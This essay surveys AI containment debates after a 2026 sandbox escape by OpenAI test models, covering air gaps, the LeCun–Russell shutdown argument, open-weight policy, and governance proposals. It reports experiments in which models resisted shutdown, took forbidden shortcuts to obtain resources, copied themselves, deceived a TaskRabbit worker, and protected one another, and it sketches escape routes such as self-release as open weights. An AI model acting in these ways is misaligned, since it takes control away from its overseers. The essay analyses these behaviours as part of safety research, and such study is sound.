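In July 2026, after OpenAI's models reached the internet from a sandbox, several security specialists recommended physical separation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said that developers need a "true air gap" because agents will look for flaws that take them to the next layer (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* reported that Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos also called for test systems with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed the incident to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy".

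His Georgetown colleague Jessica Ji wanted companies to isolate their test models more aggressively. She told CNN's Hadas Gold that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in on site. According to Gold's report, *What went wrong*, Ji also wanted a manual way to cut a model's network access.

Some of these people have a commercial interest. Accenture and Sophos sell security services, and Alspach also quotes an executive whose company runs a centre where customers can test such models safely. Ji and Shea-Blymyer work at a university and don't have that interest, so their criticism of OpenAI's precautions is probably more useful evidence.

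The incident supports both sides to some extent. Ji pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about the flaw that let the models out, which fits the pessimists' premise about hidden flaws. But the flaw mattered only because OpenAI had given the sandbox limited network access so that the models could install software. Engineers could presumably have loaded much of that software in advance. An air gap protects even against network flaws nobody has found yet, because it removes the network connection.

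### What has crossed air gaps

Air gaps have a mixed record. People carried the Stuxnet worm across the gap at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts believe the American and Israeli governments made Stuxnet. Two years before researchers uncovered it, a flash drive carried a different worm into the US military's classified networks.

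Both air gaps failed where people had to cross them for routine work, such as updating a plant's software or moving files between military computers. An AI laboratory would have the same problem, because somebody has to bring in the weights, the tests and any later fixes, and take out the results.

In some respects an AI on a disconnected machine would be worse placed than Stuxnet's makers, who had the resources of governments and could study the plant's equipment and rehearse on copies of it. The AI would have only what its keepers brought to it. But the AI has an advantage, because it produces the files that people want to carry across the gap. The false readings at Natanz are a good reason to take the survey's requirement about logs seriously, because the operators could have stopped the centrifuges but didn't know they needed to.

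The usefulness of an air gap depends largely on what information has to cross it. If developers want to know whether a model can break into computers, the result may be little more than a score, which someone can read off a screen and write down. People can closely watch a channel that carries so little, so an air gap seems a good remedy for tests of this kind. But if developers want a superintelligence to design drugs, the designs have to come out, and it makes little difference whether they leave by cable or on paper. The safe-but-useless dilemma is mostly a problem for using an AI, and much less of one for testing it.

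### The price of isolation

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden AI development. A *light* measure, such as an off switch within easy reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A *medium* one noticeably reduces the AI's performance or makes it harder to develop. A *heavy* one, such as allowing only multiple-choice answers, severely limits what developers can do with the AI. Babcock and colleagues judged that AI research in 2016 needed only light containment, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything stricter. Light containment would probably not be enough for AI that had shown it could improve itself.

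An air gap around a leading model costs much more than a software library. The developer has to set aside specialised chips that could otherwise serve customers, and engineers who are used to working remotely have to travel to them. If a test needs more software, someone has to carry it in, whereas an online machine could download it in seconds. Isolation may also make some tests less informative, because a model that would misuse a live website can't do so without access to one, and it may recognise an imitation.

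Developers might accept all this if their rivals did too. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that companies are in a global race to dominate AI and to make models that can improve themselves, and that they have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them. If he is right, developers are racing to build the kind of system for which Babcock and colleagues thought light containment would fail, and the race discourages them from using heavier containment.

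Even a moderate slowdown could matter. If isolating its AI slows a developer's research by a fifth, after two years the developer will have made about 19 months of progress, nearly five months less than an otherwise equal rival that didn't isolate its AI. A company that believes its rivals are careless might even argue that safety requires it to stay ahead of them, and that this justifies taking a little less care itself.

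Rules that bound every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. Gold noted in July 2026 that scientists who experiment on dangerous viruses must follow strict rules to prevent escapes, while no such rules covered AI agents. So even if the engineers are right that better containers are possible, somebody probably has to make developers use them. Governments would find it easier to require isolation for the most dangerous tests than for AI in general, because a test ties up some of a company's chips for a limited time, whereas disconnecting its products would remove much of what customers pay for.

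## The case that escape is the wrong thing to fear

Some sceptics doubt that a powerful AI might try to escape, as the pessimists and the engineers both assume, or doubt that the possibility deserves much worry. They make three claims that people often treat as one, though each could be true even if the other two were false. The first is that a machine has no drive to leave unless someone gives it one. The second is that a mind cut off from the world could never become superintelligent. The third is that talk of runaway AI borrows from fiction and takes effort away from ordinary problems.

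### A machine with no reason to leave

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that AI would have no reason to seek survival or dominance. LeCun had recently shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He and Zador argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and they see no reason for AI to have one, since it never went through natural selection. They also argue that intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but doesn't supply them. People tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others. But orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals, live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

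Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks any goal is enough to give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. He made this point in a 2019 exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any final goal. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

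Suppose the chance of being switched off is *p*, and nothing else can go wrong. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone, and always succeeds if it presses the button. So the robot does best by pressing it, however small *p* is, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Leaving a sandbox could also serve a task if the operators might otherwise interrupt it or if the task needs something outside.

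Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a chance *c* that people stop the robot anyway, the robot benefits from pressing only when *c* is smaller than *p*. LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguards in the objective. If the objective gives 1 for the coffee and subtracts a penalty *k* for pressing the button, the robot presses only when *p* − *c* is greater than *k*, so with a large enough penalty it never does. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one.

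Russell replied that people already give machines the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which Russell took as proof that a competent company had chosen the wrong objective. LeCun could fairly answer that Facebook fixed it. But a penalty works only if it covers the harmful action, and designers may not think of every harmful action, just as keepers may not think of every channel. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell was not.

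LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. He is right about jobs that end, but a robot told to keep the coffee pot full would have a reason to stay switched on indefinitely.

Russell's model proves that a machine without instincts can have a reason to resist its operators, but it doesn't prove that real machines usually will. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the exchange on his website, complained that nobody in it realised they should be debating how probable power-seeking is. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that having a goal normally leads to power-seeking. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026).

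One explanation is that people want many things besides coffee. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more precisely that staying switched on may help with one of an AI's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Anyone predicting that the AI will resist shutdown has to say what all its goals are and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an AI with those goals would have a reason to accept shutdown if staying on would cause one. This second point is less reassuring about escape, because an AI could leave a sandbox without expecting a catastrophe to follow.

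### Telling a survival drive from an unfinished task

An AI that resists shutdown may value its own survival, or it may only be trying to finish its work. Researchers can tell which by changing the test.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tried changes to a similar test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

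| Change to the test | Expected if the model values survival | Expected if it is only finishing the task | Result in all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task | Some resistance | No resistance | No resistance |
| Same instructions, but the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | More resistance | No resistance | No resistance |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Some resistance | No resistance | No resistance |

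The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini and 500 times with each OpenAI model. The results support LeCun and Zador, although Gemini sometimes suspected that the shutdown message was a trick, so its behavior in those runs may not show how it would respond to a real threat. Clear instructions didn't work equally well everywhere. In Schlatter's tests, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

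The results are also roughly what Russell would predict. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions had only overridden it in one case. One of the researchers replied that there is a narrow version of the idea, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current job, and a general version, in which training leaves a model inclined to preserve itself whatever the job. He thought the narrow version fully explained the results. Evidence for the general version would be a model that had finished its work, had clear instructions to stop, and still tried to keep running or get out.

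*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in more ordinary office work. It tested ten models on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of credits, and the model could request more or take another team's without approval. Across 1,680 runs, models took such shortcuts 86 times, about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

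The models took shortcuts mainly when they needed them. When the official procedure was open, they took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the number rose to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In another comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, its use fell from 17 of 210 runs to 1 when the researchers made it useless. A model that sought resources regardless of need would presumably have kept taking it.

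This supports Russell's account of where the motive comes from and LeCun's view that designers can restrain it. When GPT-5.5 found the official route to more credits blocked, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Restraints like these help, but they don't always work.

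A motive might also come from imitation. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve one another. It suggested that the models might be imitating human data, in which people protect their families and even strangers. The researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation. If imitation is part of the explanation, the evolutionary argument has a gap, because AI that didn't go through natural selection still learned from text written by humans, who did.

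### Intelligence needs a world

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, objected to Chalmers's leakproof singularity on different grounds. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so a closed system could never become superintelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

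If he is right, keepers who followed Chalmers's precaution and cut the AI off completely from outside information would also stop it from becoming superintelligent. The AI would then pose little danger, but they would also gain little from it.

Chalmers replied that developers could build in whatever bodies and culture intelligence requires. They could give the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the mind. This would take more computing power, but he saw no other obstacle. The reply seems right for subjects in which a simulated world can supply correct answers, such as programming, since a program that crashes in a sealed computer would usually crash outside it too. It is less convincing for medicine, because a simulated patient is only as accurate as its makers' understanding of real ones.

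Developers could also train an AI first and isolate it afterwards. Heylighen's argument is about how a mind becomes intelligent, and a mind can keep what it has learned after it is isolated, just as a surgeon who retires to a remote island still knows anatomy. This is closer to current practice, since companies train models on data from the world before testing them in a sandbox.

Heylighen's argument is even less reassuring about a connected AI. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries again is acting on an environment and learning from the result, even without a body. By his reasoning, more contact with the world should make such an agent more capable. If superhuman intelligence does emerge from the whole network, it would have no enclosure to escape from, and it would already include the people who might have contained it.

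LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that current AI systems aren't smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean news report, *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software they mostly reproduce existing human knowledge, and that robots need a new kind of AI that can anticipate what comes next. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs, to build that kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in the limits of current systems. His exception for software also matters here, because getting out of a sandbox is mostly a software problem.

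### Borrowed from fiction

Zador and LeCun trace the fear of an AI takeover to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself, and *The Terminator*, in which the defence network Skynet starts a nuclear war. They think such stories distract people from more likely harms, including AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems that lives depend on.

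Quanta Magazine's essay finds the same kind of storytelling in accounts of real experiments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had lied about being human. The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire someone, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. In that test, researchers had told the model that it should pursue its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered.

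The essay is right that these cases are poor evidence of a will to survive. They are better evidence that a model will deceive people or copy files when that serves a goal someone has given it. Mitchell dismisses the idea that today's AI has a survival instinct, but she still worries about systems with access to people's bank accounts. She says the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". Whether a fear comes from fiction also has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

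LeCun applied the charge to the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes while trying to finish assigned tasks. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable. His description of the sandboxes is more persuasive than his description of the agents, because OpenAI had asked them to complete tests and nobody had asked them to break into another company. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tests were effectively impossible to complete as intended, the same condition that produced most shortcuts in the office tasks.

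The complaint that fear of escape takes effort from more important subjects resembles one about the singularity that Chalmers had answered years earlier. He wrote that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good defence of a small research field, but a weaker one of letting the subject dominate public debate, because legislators and newspapers can't spread their attention across subjects the way millions of people can.

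### What survives when agents stay online

AI agents already work on the internet for hours or days at a time. Heylighen's claim barely applies to them, because they aren't isolated.

The argument that an AI has no instinct to survive still holds, but it becomes less reassuring as jobs get longer. Suppose that in any hour there is a 1% chance that someone permanently stops an agent. Over a three-day job, that chance rises to about 52%. If escaping would remove this risk but carried a 10% chance of being caught and stopped, it would improve the agent's odds of finishing the three-day job and worsen its odds of finishing a one-hour job. This is true even if the agent has no wish to survive. Whether it escaped would depend on how well its training had taught it to accept an unfinished job.

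The claim about attention is the strongest, at least the part about ordinary security. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a good reason to spend less time on an AI's possible hidden goals and more on securing the sandbox. Escape is still worth worrying about, because a security failure is how an agent would get out. Kapoor and Narayanan don't consider the security of AI agents a solved problem, and they expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

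## Containment or openness: what the dispute turns on

Most of the arguments so far concern an AI that only its developer possesses. But anyone can download some of the world's most capable models, and the writers who prefer openness and defence to containment welcome this. The dispute is hard to follow because it merges the choice of whether to connect an AI to a network with the choice of whether to release its weights.

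### Two choices, four combinations

Anthropic's assistant Claude is connected to the internet and reads web pages for its users, but Anthropic doesn't let them download its weights. The models that Airbnb uses in customer support are also connected, but their weights have been released. They come from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

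In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in what the company called "a highly isolated environment", but the isolation was inadequate (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

To isolate a released model, someone only has to download the weights and disconnect the computer from the internet. Hugging Face came close to this while investigating the July break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it analysed the attack by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, and none of the attacker's data left them.

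Whoever runs a copy of a model decides whether to connect it to the internet, and can change that decision at any time. Once a developer releases the weights, though, it can't undo the release. OpenAI could disconnect its test models in July, but Z.ai can't disconnect other people's copies of GLM-5.2. A developer can therefore contain every copy of a model only while it withholds the weights, although a model whose weights are withheld can still be connected to the internet.

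If isolation failed, an AI could also end up released as an open-weight model. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke argues that today's largest models are too big to hide, because one might need twenty or thirty of the best chips and their owner would notice. But hosting companies rush to offer every strong new open-weight model, so if an AI's weights were released under the name of an unknown laboratory, other people might pay to run it. Goedecke concedes that obtaining the weights would probably be the hardest part.

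### Why Schneier calls control futile

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks it is too late to contain AI. His August 2026 essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* lists controls that governments and companies have tried or proposed, including limiting models to selected users, restricting exports of models and chips, blocking certain questions, requiring kill switches and pausing research. He calls all of them futile. Most apply in only one country, and most don't affect a model that people run on their own machines. He says all of them ignore how fast AI is developing around the world.

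He thinks any American lead is now only a few months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open model that he says rivals the American ones. Better scaffolding can also make up for a weaker model. The Czech company Aisle, for example, used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws.

Schneier therefore wants policy to shift to defence. The skills that help a model attack a network also help it defend one, so nobody can provide the defensive skills without the offensive ones. Newer models will attack software that older models wrote, which means defenders need the most capable models available. Since he sees no prospect of a worldwide agreement, he asks the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills.

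Hugging Face's experience is the best practical evidence for his view. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in to analyse. They first tried leading commercial models, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved a lot of real attack material and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, the staff did in hours what would usually take days. They also avoided sending another company credentials that the attacker had touched.

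Hugging Face itself wrote that this is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. Developers could vet defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them. Schneier notes that some American companies already have such access, and he guesses that Hugging Face didn't because of its French origins. Vetting would not have kept the attack data in-house, though, so open weights would still have had an advantage. The episode gives less support to Schneier's claim that defenders need the best models, since the model that helped was months behind the best ones.

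Schneier also says many models could have done what OpenAI's did in July. Tests from the time suggest that few could have done it without much better scaffolding. Willison reports results from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, which measures how many of 898 known software flaws a model can turn into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120, while most others succeeded with fewer than 15. Aisle had reproduced the discovery of flaws, but exploiting them is a separate skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a similar test, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

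"Futile" is also stronger than what Schneier had written two months earlier in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*. He said there that a ban would at best delay the problem briefly, but that the delay might be useful if the world used it to work out what to do. A control that provides a useful delay isn't futile, so his objection is really that no existing institution could use the time, which is a political judgement and could change.

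His essay is also about models that already exist. If thousands of people have a model that can break into computers, it is too late to withhold that model. As far as anyone knows, no superintelligence is in circulation. To extend his argument to superintelligence, he would have to show that somebody will build one whatever governments do, and that others will soon match it.

### Scrutiny and concentrated power

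Two older arguments for openness apply even if control is possible. One is that people find more flaws in a system that anyone can examine. The other is that closed AI gives too much power to too few people.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, cites open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, as evidence that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. It also argues that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Brookings adds that a handful of dominant companies might capture their regulators and keep newcomers out.

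Many of the signatories would profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and several others rent out servers. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI and Google did, even though both keep their best models closed.

The comparison with open-source software works only in part. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, a programmer can usually read the faulty lines, write a fix and release it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. A fix also helps only if people install it, and someone using a model to attack hospitals won't install an update that makes it refuse. Researchers may therefore learn a lot about the next model by studying open weights without making existing copies any safer.

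Open weights do benefit researchers, though. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), some safety research requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. AISI can get special access to closed models that most researchers can't.

### Restraint before training

Peter Barnett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of control. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), he argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training is the last stage they could realistically police.

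His main reason is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Governments could monitor the relatively few large data centres that hold most AI computing power, but they would have much more trouble finding every small group of machines that could run a copy.

A government also could not prove to a rival that it had deleted a model, even if it had done so in good faith. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and it affects withheld models as much as released ones. If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model and kept it private, he would want governments to monitor how the company used its chips and watch for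 any transfer of the weights, though he thinks even this might come too late.

He proposes an international agreement that would:

- forbid training runs above a set amount of computing;
- gather AI chips into monitored data centres;
- track the production of new chips;
- restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade.

People could keep using existing models. Barnett applies the limit to models that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help someone build such a model, or be modified to do either.

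The training limit would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years at the slower rate, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 of the same chips, which a government could probably still find. At the faster rate, it would take about 28. How long the plan could work therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers don't know well, which is why Barnett would restrict research too.

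Barnett also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and he takes this as a reason to act early. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning would have justified stopping years ago, before much of what people now value in AI existed. Barnett partly answers this objection by recommending measures short of a halt for now. He wants to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop ways to monitor data centres, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks with China. These measures would have drawbacks, especially for buyers who want their own hardware, but they would leave the decision about a halt open.

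### Open, but not Chinese

In November 2026, US House committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

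The chairs want Washington to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. But they don't oppose releasing weights. They complain that the United States has no open models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want American developers to build some. On release, they are closer to Schneier than to Barnett, though they disagree with Schneier about how much a model's origin matters.

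*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives the report's figures. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That traffic is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren finds the report vague about the actual dangers. Its warning about flaws that ordinary security checks might miss applies, he says, to any AI. DoorDash, one of the companies in the report, told the committees that it treats everything such models produce as untrusted.

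The report also supports Barnett's point about hardware. The 60% figure could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs one on its own machines leaves no billing record with OpenRouter. Two congressional committees investigated for seven months and still couldn't say how widely law-abiding American companies use these models. Finding people who wanted to hide their copies would be much harder.

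### How many months behind

The longer open models lag behind closed ones, the more time withholding weights gains, and a lag of a few weeks gains almost none. Several groups have tried to measure the lag by finding how long ago the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, contains three such estimates. The CAISI figures below come from comparing release dates.

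| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates support Schneier's claim that the lead is a matter of months, but they don't show that it is disappearing. AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range. The groups use different tests, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

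In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models may therefore be further behind on long, independent work than on short tasks. Long, independent work matters more for loss of control, but AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

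The true gap might be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would mean a true lag of nearly eight. AISI suspects that its own estimate slightly overstates the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

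Measuring the lag in months also obscures the size of the gap in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If AI progress speeds up, the same six-month lag would mean a much larger gap.

The lag is not fixed either. Open models stay close because a few companies, most of them Chinese, pay to train them and then give them away. According to an article in Just Security (2026), Chinese developers rely on smuggled American chips, data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they use to train their own. If that is right, controls on chips and copying could lengthen the lag. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Beijing also appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most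 advanced models. A single government might then achieve much of what Schneier thinks would require a worldwide agreement.

### Attackers and defenders

A six-month lag may be enough if defenders use it well. AISI describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Whether they can prepare in time depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

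When a software maker publishes a security fix, anyone who studies it can find the flaw, and users remain exposed until they install the update. Working out an attack from a fix used to take rare expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working on its own, had built 8 working attacks from 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar, for about $1,000 per attack, with fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The two tests differ, but they suggest that a skill Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April was partly available to anyone by the autumn.

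AI has helped defenders too. Organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find and repair many flaws in their own software. Hugging Face used AI to help detect and analyse the July intrusion. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2025) imagines "self-healing" networks, in which an organisation's own AI agents find flaws and write fixes without waiting for the software maker.

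Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can block millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is an overstatement. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right that defenders can share what they learn, but Papadatos is more persuasive about the next few years. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive. Better AI shortens only part of that work.

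In the long run the balance might favour defence, since AI could remove many flaws before anyone sells the software. This hope is specific to software, where a repair is very easy to copy, whereas society can't send an update to everyone's immune system. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested. AI's success in repairing software is little evidence that defenders could cope with the consequences of those answers.

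Superintelligence adds another difficulty to the plan, which Schneier raises in his own essay. He compares AI models to genies because they may grant a request in a way that nobody wanted, and a defender's AI could do the same. Giving defenders more capable models helps against human attackers, but it helps against an uncontrolled AI only if those models do what the defenders intend.

### Undoing a release

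The two sides largely agree that modified versions of a released model are difficult to trace or reverse. The Microsoft letter concedes this, even though it argues for openness.

Safeguards inside the weights do little to change this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing attacks. People who run a model themselves can also remove its refusals.

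The two sides disagree about what follows from the irreversibility of release. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back a released one, so under uncertainty there is a good reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on the model. The release of a 2023 chatbot is as irreversible as any other, but almost nobody worries about it, because newer systems have overtaken it and defenders have adapted. The danger fades less easily if a model can help build its own successors, which is one reason Barnett's definition covers models that could speed up AI research.

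Supporters of openness can answer that withholding advanced AI may also be hard to reverse. If two or three companies controlled the only advanced AI for a decade, they might become too powerful for anyone to make them share it. The fear is reasonable, but people have some experience of breaking up monopolies and none of recalling a file from everyone who has a copy.

Governments have so far scrutinized closed models, which a developer could still withdraw, more than open ones. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

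### Whom to trust with control

Much of the dispute is about who would do the withholding. Schneier objects that AI companies race one another and keep their safety decisions secret, then ask the public to trust them. He wants public funding for open models whose origins and biases people can inspect. The House chairs distrust Beijing. Barnett would rely on governments that inspect one another. His plan would give them a great deal of power, including the power to restrict research and possibly to interview researchers regularly about their work.

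Events in June 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, the US government used its export powers to ban foreigners from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't commit to a technology that officials can switch off, and will use Chinese models instead. But the ban also shows that a government can stop people from using a closed model within days, which it could not have done with GLM-5.2. Whether that is reassuring depends on who can shut a model off and why they do it. Schneier thinks the ban achieved nothing, but he and someone worried about superintelligence could agree on all the facts.

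### Where "futile" and "do not build it" part

Schneier and Barnett both assume that nobody can reliably control a capable model once it exists. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view about superintelligence. The engineers who favour containment disagree, at least about models that developers withhold and test carefully.

Schneier concludes from this premise that society should prepare for models it can't control, while Barnett concludes that governments should be able to stop anyone from training the most dangerous ones. They disagree mainly about whether governments could do that. Schneier thinks a research pause would be futile because nobody could impose it on the whole world. Barnett acknowledges that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but he thinks they might if they saw the alternative as catastrophe. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union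 let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing the option of restraint by how hard each is to reverse. He classes states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett therefore thinks the political obstacle that Schneier treats as decisive could still change. Schneier has the better account of politics in 2026, but his account doesn't rule out a political change after a serious disaster or a narrowly avoided one.

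They also differ over what society could survive. Turning to defence is sensible if people can repair the damage done by models that get out, as has been the case so far with the hacking models of 2026. It is a poor plan against a superintelligence that could defeat the defences, and Schneier doesn't claim otherwise in his essay.

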